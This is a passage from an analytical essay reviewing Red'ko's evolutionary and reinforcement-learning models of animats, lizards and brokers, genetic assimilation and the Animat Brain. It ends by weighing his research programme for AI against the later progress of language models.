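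This is the closest any of these models comes to showing a step up the ladder, but the step is small. The modellers supplied the two motivations, their formulas and the inputs that carry them, and evolution found only how to use them. The comparison is also confounded, because both motivations are functions of the agent's energy, and the agents without them had no information about their own energy. The result may show the value of sensing energy more than the value of motivation. A third population, with raw energy as an input, would have helped to separate the two. The published curves also show only example runs, with no count of how often each outcome recurred.

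These agents could not remember anything either. Lakhman and Burtsev (2012), in *Neuroevolution Results in Emergence of Short-Term Memory for Goal-Directed Behavior*, later evolved agents with several competing goals and with feedback in their networks, and these agents did evolve short-term memory. Part of it lay in groups of cells that specialised in alternative actions, and part in slow activity that preserved a trace of the previous choice.

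### Lizards and brokers

Red'ko's next models let agents learn as well as evolve. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and those followed by reward become more likely. Nobody tells the agent what it should have done. It receives only a reward or a punishment r(t) at each step, and it tries to maximise the total

U(t) = r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

where γ lies between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value. The agent keeps an estimate V of this total for each situation and corrects it by the error

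δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t),

the difference between what it now expects, after one more step of experience, and what it expected before.

Learning can affect evolution through genetic assimilation, in which a skill that each generation first has to learn becomes inborn after a number of generations. This is often called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who wrote about it in 1896. It looks like Lamarck's idea that offspring inherit what their parents acquired, but it needs only ordinary selection.

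Red'ko's 2010 article describes a model that he built with O. V. Red'ko. The agents are imaginary lizards that benefit from basking on a stone when it is warm and keeping their heat in a burrow when it is cold. Each lizard has neural networks that forecast the temperature and choose where to go. The model keeps two sets of weights for these networks.

1. At birth a lizard receives the set G from its parent. Its working set W starts as an exact copy, so W = G.
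2. The temperature rises and falls in a regular wave with a period of 20 steps. At each step the lizard forecasts the next change and chooses the stone or the burrow. Good choices increase its resource R.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts W throughout the lizard's life. G does not change.
4. After 1,000 steps, or 50 temperature cycles, the generation ends. Offspring receive G with small mutations, and W disappears with the parent.

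The last step keeps inheritance Darwinian, because nothing a lizard learns enters G. But a lizard whose G is close to a good strategy learns it faster and collects more resource, so selection favours that G. Over generations, the inherited weights approach those that earlier lizards had to learn.

Red'ko compared a single lizard that only learned, a population that only evolved, and a population that did both. He averaged the results for each over 1,000 runs. Learning and evolution together raised the best lizard's resource more effectively than either alone. In an example run, the best lizard in each of the first two generations spent 200 to 400 steps learning before it began to gain resource. By the fifth generation, the best lizard behaved well from birth, and learning improved its behavior little. According to Red'ko, assimilation takes three to five generations.

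That speed reflects the simplicity of the task more than anything about real animals. A lizard has only two options, and the temperature follows a perfectly regular wave, so there is very little to inherit. In a changing climate, a fixed strategy could even be a handicap.

The lizard model closely resembles an earlier stockbroker model from *A model of evolution and learning* (Red'ko, Mosalov and Prokhorov, 2005), in which an agent keeps all its capital in either shares or cash and has to forecast the share price. In his 2007 article, Red'ko remarked that the price could be replaced with temperature without changing anything essential. The broker model also showed assimilation by the fifth generation, but this hardly counts as independent confirmation because the designs are so similar.

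The 2005 paper gives a clearer measure of what learning contributes. The share price moved in a wave between 1 and 2, with a period of 20 steps, and a generation lasted 200 steps. Perfect foresight would therefore double an agent's capital ten times, for a score of 10 ln 2, or about 6.9. Evolution alone reached 6.5, and evolution with learning reached the same score sooner. Learning alone reached 5.4, even after 2,500 periods of 200 steps. It found a second-best strategy, in which the agent kept its shares through small falls and sold them only for large ones. Learning therefore sped up the search here but did not improve the final score. Assimilation appeared reliably only when generations lasted 1,000 steps or more, which gave agents enough time to learn something useful.

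The brokers' forecasts were often badly wrong. On an irregular price series, one agent predicted changes about 25 times too large, and another got their direction backwards, yet both traded almost optimally. Red'ko concluded that practice is not the criterion of truth, contradicting a familiar Marxist maxim. This conclusion is a problem for his own argument about logic, which depends on success in life favouring correct thinking. But the forecasts did keep the shape of the real curve, and the rest of the agent's control system could use them despite their errors because it had evolved along with them.

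Red'ko's explanation was that mutation shaped the weights more than learning did in such short generations. Evolution also had a simpler task, since it only had to favour the right choice between two actions, while learning had to forecast the price, estimate the value of each outcome and then choose. He concluded that he should be cautious about using this learning scheme as a building block for the Animat Brain.

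### How learning can hide the genes

Red'ko could not see how assimilation happened in the broker model because so many weights changed at once. He therefore returned to binary strings in *Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution* (2014). Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had shown in 1987 that learning can guide evolution to an optimum, and Giles Mayley had studied in 1997 how learning can also hinder evolution. Both studies had included the mixing of parents' genes, but Red'ko left it out so that he could follow a single number, the distance from the best string.

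The model has 100 organisms, each with a genotype of 100 symbols. The phenotype, which represents the organism's neural connections, begins as a copy of the genotype and then learns for two steps. At each step, every symbol takes a random value. If the value matches the best string, the organism keeps it; otherwise the old symbol returns. A wrong symbol has an even chance of being corrected at each step, so the average number of errors falls from 50 to 25 and then to 12.5. This is far easier than reinforcement learning, because the organism is told whether each symbol is correct.

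Fitness depends on ρ, the number of errors left after learning:

f = exp(−ρ) + ε,

where ε is one millionth and represents luck. Without learning, a typical organism has 50 errors, and exp(−50) is about 10⁻²². Luck swamps it, all organisms are equally fit for practical purposes, and the population does not improve at all. After learning, exp(−12.5) is about 4 millionths, so differences between organisms begin to matter. Those with the fewest errors after learning tend to be those that were born with fewer, and their genotypes fill the next generation. This is genetic assimilation in its simplest form.

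Red'ko calls learning's acceleration of evolution radical, but it depends on how he models selection. When he kept exactly the better half of the population each generation, instead of using roulette-wheel selection, evolution without learning found the best genotype in about 100 generations. He objects that this requires calculating fitness far more precisely than nature could, which is reasonable because real selection is noisy. The model shows that learning can make evolution succeed when differences between genotypes would otherwise be too small for selection to act on, but it doesn't show how often this happens in animals.

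With strong learning, however, the average genotype stopped improving while it still had about 6.2 wrong symbols. Learning corrects three in four wrong symbols before selection acts, so a bad gene seldom does much harm. Mayley had named this the hiding effect. Red'ko writes that learning finds the best phenotype regardless of the genotype. This is a little too strong, because under his rules an organism born with six errors corrects all of them only about 18 per cent of the time. Selection therefore still acts on the genes, but more weakly. When he halved the chance of trying a new symbol, evolution was slower but reached an average of 1.4 errors. When he switched learning off after 1,000 generations, the errors fell abruptly and the population found the best genotype.

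Learning also takes time and energy and involves mistakes. To account for this, Red'ko multiplied fitness by exp(−αd), where d is the number of symbols that learning changed and α, which sets the penalty for each change, was 1. The population then reached the best genotype within 200 generations, and the hiding effect vanished. He explains that the penalty favours organisms that need to learn little.

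The algebra suggests a plainer reading. Learning in this model only ever turns wrong symbols into right ones, so an organism born with g errors that corrects d of them ends with g − d. Its fitness is then

f = exp(−d) × {exp(−(g − d)) + ε} = exp(−g) + ε exp(−d).

The main term depends only on g, the errors at birth. At the values Red'ko chose, the penalty for learning exactly cancels its benefit and also shrinks the luck term, which had previously outweighed everything else. The result is almost the original quasispecies model, which needs about 100 generations for a string of this length. The speed-up in this run therefore comes from the penalty, which makes genetic differences affect selection again, and hardly from learning itself. With a smaller α, learning would keep some of its benefit but would also still hide some genetic differences from selection.

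One of Red'ko's stated assumptions is that the genotype and the phenotype have the same form. The lizards and brokers share this feature, since G and W are sets of weights for the same network. Mutations can therefore directly encode anything an agent can learn. Animal genomes do not specify the strength of each connection in the brain, so a skill that is easy to learn may be hard to reach by mutation, and assimilation could take far longer than five generations or never happen.

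## A research programme for artificial intelligence

Red'ko thought that the study of cognitive evolution could do for artificial intelligence (AI) what solid-state physics had done for microelectronics, a field he had worked in. In his 2007 chapter, he argued that physicists studied solids out of interest, whatever the applications, and built most of the science behind microelectronics. The origin of human intelligence is also interesting in its own right, so scientists would study it anyway and AI developers could use their results.

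The claim could mean that cognitive evolution is a useful science for AI developers to draw on or, more strongly, that they cannot reach human-level AI without it. The phrase "the natural way" in Red'ko's titles hints at the stronger reading, but his arguments support only the weaker one. He wrote that this research "can be" a basis for AI, and in his 2006 article he hoped that pure and applied research would enrich each other. AI was only one of four reasons he gave there for doing the research, along with scientific curiosity, the philosophical question about logic, and the prestige of science. In 2010 he left AI out of his closing list of reasons, although he still named it as an application of adaptive behaviour models.

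In 2006 he made one stronger claim, that the fate of applied work depends on a serious scientific foundation. Even if this is true, it would show only that AI needs some science, not necessarily his. It is also not always true, since steam engines had pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of them in 1824.

The analogy is loose. Physicists study the same silicon that is used in chips, but an AI program is not an animal, so findings about animals apply to it only if the two work on the same principles. Solid-state physics also explains how silicon conducts, and engineers can ignore how silicon formed. The closest counterpart for AI would be a theory of how brains think now, so Red'ko needs a separate reason for studying evolutionary history. The best reason is probably practical, since early nervous systems were simpler and modellers can start with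 something they understand.

### The five-part plan

Red'ko set out a plan for the research in 2006 and repeated it with small changes in 2010:

1. Build animats with several natural needs: food, reproduction and safety.
2. Find out how nervous systems got from raw signals to concepts. A dog seems to have the concepts "master", "stranger" and "food", which Red'ko describes as mental counterparts of words that the animal cannot speak.
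3. Explain how animals form and store memories of causal links, such as the link behind a conditioned reflex.
4. Study how animals draw inferences from what they have stored, and how close their logic is to ours.
5. Trace how animal communication led to human language, and how language then helped logic to develop.

By 2010 there was some work on each part, much of it by other groups. On needs, Red'ko's group had built simple agents with all three. He had also worked with Valentin Nepomnyashchikh and E. E. Popov on a model of caddisfly larvae, which live on the beds of ponds and streams and glue particles together into a tube that they carry around. Large, flat particles save a larva time and protein, but it can judge size only by touch and cannot know how long a better particle will take to find. In the model, the larva's motivation to go on building is

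M(t) = k₁M(t−1) + ξ(t) + I(t),

where k₁ is slightly below 1, so that motivation fades slowly, and ξ is a random variation. The last term, I(t), is a constant k₂ times the relative difference in area between the particle the larva is testing and the one it tested before. A particle twice as large as the last adds k₂ to the motivation, and one half as large subtracts k₂/2. While M is high the larva keeps attaching particles, and when M is low it looks elsewhere. Like real larvae, the simulated ones mostly attached large particles, and the number they attached varied widely.

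Red'ko and Nepomnyashchikh then turned this rule into a method for finding the minimum of a mathematical function. The search keeps its direction while "motivation" is high and changes direction at random when motivation is low. This lets the search quickly find a ravine in the function and then move along the bottom. The method is a small example of what Red'ko hoped for, a biological model that gives engineers a technique. But he says himself that it is analogous to a method Israel Gelfand and Mikhail Tsetlin published in 1961.

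On concepts, Red'ko cited agents that formed simple generalised images while searching a grid for food, which he called a very simplified first stage. His example for causal memory could have been NOMAD, a wheeled robot from Gerald Edelman's Neurosciences Institute. Using 90,000 simulated neurons, it learned to find a hidden platform in 10 to 20 attempts, and connections that reflected cause and effect formed in its model of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. On inference, Vityaev and Demin had shown that an animat using logical rules could find food more effectively than one using reinforcement learning. On communication, Marocco and Nolfi had evolved groups of four robots that had to divide themselves equally between two feeding places. After 2,000 generations, the robots did this fairly reliably, using five sounds that differed only in loudness.

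Red'ko did not think this work amounted to a theory. He wrote in the 2010 paper that researchers had some small fragments of the picture but could not yet see the whole. The fragments are also hard to combine, because the larva model uses one equation while NOMAD imitates brain regions in detail. A better larva model would not help explain how concepts arose.

### Functional systems and the Animat Brain

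The Animat Brain was Red'ko's attempt at a common design for such models. He based it on the functional system, which Pyotr Anokhin proposed in the 1930s as an alternative to the reflex. A reflex ends with an action. A functional system continues until the animal gets the result it needs, and it works in a cycle:

1. The brain combines the animal's strongest current need with its memories and with what it perceives.
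2. It settles on one action.
3. While preparing the movement, it forms a template of the result it expects. Anokhin called this template the acceptor of the action result.
4. The animal acts, and the brain compares the actual result with the template. If they differ, the cycle starts again.

Suppose a thirsty dog goes to its bowl expecting water and finds it empty. The mismatch sends its brain back to the first stage, and the dog may try a puddle instead.

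Anokhin's theory came from physiological experiments and was, as Red'ko says, general and intuitive, so programming it required supplying the mathematics. *Theory of Functional Systems, Adaptive Critics and Neural Networks* (Red'ko, Prokhorov and Burtsev, 2004) was a first attempt to do this. It describes an animat with a hierarchy of functional systems, with survival at the top, the main needs below it and tactical goals below those. Each system contains two neural networks. One predicts the situation that would follow each available action, and the other, the critic, estimates the future reward to expect from each predicted situation. The animat usually takes the action with the best estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random to keep exploring. If danger appears while the animat is looking for food, the system responsible for safety can interrupt the search. The animat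 can also copy a reliable skill into a long-term version that no longer learns, and return to the learning version if the skill's predictions start to fail.

In the version in Red'ko's 2006 article, the networks in each functional system have different jobs:

Controller: S(t) → A(t)

Model: S(t), A(t) → predicted S(t+1)

The situation S(t) is everything the animat senses at time t, both outside and inside itself, and A(t) is its action. The Controller selects the action, and the Model predicts the next situation. Only one functional system is active at a time. After each action, control passes along a link to the next functional system.

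The animat then learns in one of two ways, depending on how accurate its prediction was. If the prediction was roughly right, the animat does fine tuning, in which it strengthens the Controller connections that led to reward, weakens those that led to punishment, and corrects the Model's predictions. It adjusts recently active systems as well as the current one, so it can learn chains of actions. If the prediction was badly wrong, the animat begins a coarse search, in which it changes the links between functional systems, generates new systems at random and keeps those that best serve the current goal.

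The split makes sense, because small corrections are little use to an animal that has misunderstood its whole situation. But in a highly random environment, an animat would predict badly however well it had learned, and it could go on rebuilding itself for no benefit. The 2006 version also gives up a simple but useful form of planning, in which the 2004 animat compared the predicted results of several actions before choosing one. In 2006 the Controller chooses an action before the Model predicts its result. This follows Anokhin's order more closely, but the animat now uses the prediction only to learn.

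The project remained mostly a design. The 2004 paper has no simulations. *Project "Animat Brain"* (Red'ko, Anokhin and colleagues, 2006) describes the principles and one model, of predictive behaviour in a world of cells with landmarks. In the 2006 version of his plan, Red'ko wanted to base the first part on the Animat Brain, but the 2010 version of that part does not mention it.

### From web agents to a society of animats

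Red'ko's most direct attempt at an application was a model of agents living on the internet, which he built with Ben Goertzel and Yuri Macklakov, with support from the company Webmind. They presented it at a workshop in 2001, but dblp does not list the presentation. The 2007 chapter describes a population spread over several sites, or "lobes". Agents can mate within a lobe, fly to another, and tell each other about conditions elsewhere. They need energy and knowledge, and each agent has to solve a task before it can eat.

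Each agent has one neural network that chooses what to do and another that solves tasks. The first changes only by evolution, while the second also learns during the agent's life, using a method that David Ackley and Michael Littman had devised. If an agent chooses the second of three answers, the model records the choice as (0, 1, 0). A reward trains the network towards that pattern, and a punishment trains it towards the opposite, (1, 0, 1). Punishment makes the agent more likely to give either of the other answers, although at least one of them may also be wrong.

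Red'ko imagined high-tech companies each keeping a population of agents. A supervisor would reward the agents for forecasting a market or finding a business partner, and would gradually make the tasks harder. But he reports only that in preliminary simulations the agents found simple forms of adaptive behaviour.

The chapter ends by proposing a route from such agents to human-level intelligence. The first steps combine methods from Red'ko's earlier models: evolving simple instincts, adding learning, and giving the agent several needs. The strongest need at each moment would determine which gains counted as rewards. For example, a hungry agent would learn from finding food but not from finding shelter. He counts knowledge as one of the needs, which would make the agent curious.

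The next stage is an animat with a model of the world and what he calls "dog-level" intelligence. When it is hungry, activity in its network revives stored patterns of meat and of the places where it has seen meat. The animat uses these to predict the results of possible actions and choose one. Its concepts are groups of neurons that have become linked by firing together, and connections between the groups let it make simple inferences. Red'ko thought this stage the most important for both science and AI, but he did not explain its central mechanism, prediction. He calls it "rather non-trivial" and asks the reader to imagine that the animat can do it.

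In the last stage, a society of these animats develops a language and invents numerals to plan collective actions, reaching the level of a tribe of ancient hunters. Some of the animats then begin to think about thinking, as the mathematicians and philosophers of ancient Greece did. Red'ko calls this stage "quite fantastic". It has to cover nearly all the cognitive development between a dog and a mathematician, and the only method he suggests for building it is to let the animats communicate.

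### Crows, knowledge and insight

Several of the later papers that dblp lists concern the harder parts of the plan. Red'ko's 2015 and 2016 models of how New Caledonian crows form plans belong under inference. His 2022 model with Sokhova, of an agent that forms its own simple knowledge base, connects inference with memory. *Computational modeling of insight processes and artificial cognitive ontogeny* (Red'ko, Samsonovich and Klimov, 2023) covers insight, the sudden discovery of a solution, and the development of an artificial mind within a single lifetime, which has no separate place in the five-part plan. Red'ko also returned to the beginning of the story in 2021, in a paper with David Saakian on a simple self-reproducing system.

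Crows were a good choice of animal. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) tested them on problems that required keeping in mind the identity and location of different tools and pieces of apparatus. The researchers concluded that the crows can plan several actions ahead. This puts them with Köhler's apes on the ladder of Red'ko, who credits those apes with a model of their surroundings.

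But it is difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether an animal has such a model. Stockholm University's *Great apes and ravens plan without thinking* describes simulations of earlier planning experiments with those animals. In the simulations, a learning program that could not imagine future events learned to plan as well as the animals had. Although the simulations did not cover Gruber's crows, they mean that a program that plans like a crow is weak evidence of how crows plan, unless a simpler learner fails at the same task.

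### A newer account of cognitive evolution

Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, propose an explanation for several transitions of the kind that Red'ko found missing from existing models, though they do not cite him. In their theory, evolution produces new abilities by adjusting a few settings of a single learning mechanism, such as how quickly memories strengthen and fade, rather than by inventing each ability separately.

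In one of their examples, a memory gains 1 unit each time the animal sees something, loses 0.1 units a minute, and becomes permanent at 4 units. An animal that sees the thing every five minutes will remember it permanently after 30 to 40 minutes. If it sees the thing only once an hour, the memory fades completely between sightings. Forgetting therefore works as a rough statistical test that removes coincidences. The same test limits which combinations of things an animal stores, which is necessary because 20 things can form more than a million combinations.

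Simulations by Lotem and his colleagues went from simple association to chains of associations, then to a network that represents the surroundings, and finally to networks with combinations and hierarchies. These are roughly the levels between Pavlov's dog and Köhler's apes, where Red'ko's account is least detailed. Lotem and Halpern also argue that small changes in the settings could explain why people learn sequences so much better than other animals do. They admit that the theory is unlikely to be quite right, and it does not come close to explaining deductive logic.

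Their work suggests that Red'ko asked a reasonable scientific question, but it also casts doubt on his picture of a ladder. Cleaner fish, which eat parasites off other fish, do best if they serve passing visitors before residents, because visitors will not wait. A cleaner that learns combinations too quickly can be misled by a few lucky cases in which it served the resident first and still got both meals. Faster learning is therefore not always better, and evolution may keep an animal's learning slow because that suits its surroundings.

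### AI without the ladder

By 2026, AI systems trained largely on text were proving major theorems, though nobody had first built an animat as intelligent as a dog or evolved a society of animats that invented numerals. This is strong evidence against the strong reading of Red'ko's claim. It also counts against his premise that applied work needs a serious scientific foundation, at least if the foundation must come first. Lotem and Halpern note that the internal processes of large language models are still partly opaque, so engineers got these systems to work before anyone fully understood them.

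The weak reading remains possible, though it has little support so far. A theory of cognitive evolution might still help developers, for instance those building machines that must learn slowly from their own experience. But Lotem and Halpern, who have such a theory, say that it differs from language models in basic ways. Unlike language models, their network has strict memory limits and an explicit process for building units for objects and words. They leave the question of how much the two have in common to further research.

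Some researchers still argue more boldly for the evolutionary route than Red'ko did. In *Evolving Cognitive Architectures*, Serov (2026) accepts that language models automate many tasks but thinks they are unpromising for uses far from text. He argues that pre-training ties a system to static data and to a set of elements that people have chosen, whereas an autonomous agent has to work out for itself what its sensations mean. Because his argument concerns machines acting in a changing world, success in mathematics does not settle it.

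That success also does not answer Red'ko's question about where logic came from. Language models learned from text by people who could already reason, so they began with the product of the evolution he wanted to explain. A machine that proves theorems shows that a system can acquire logic from human writing, but our ancestors had no such writing to learn from.

Red'ko's programme papers of 2006, 2007 and 2010 contain nothing about large language models, AI risk, alignment or regulation, and neither do the titles dblp lists for him up to 2023.
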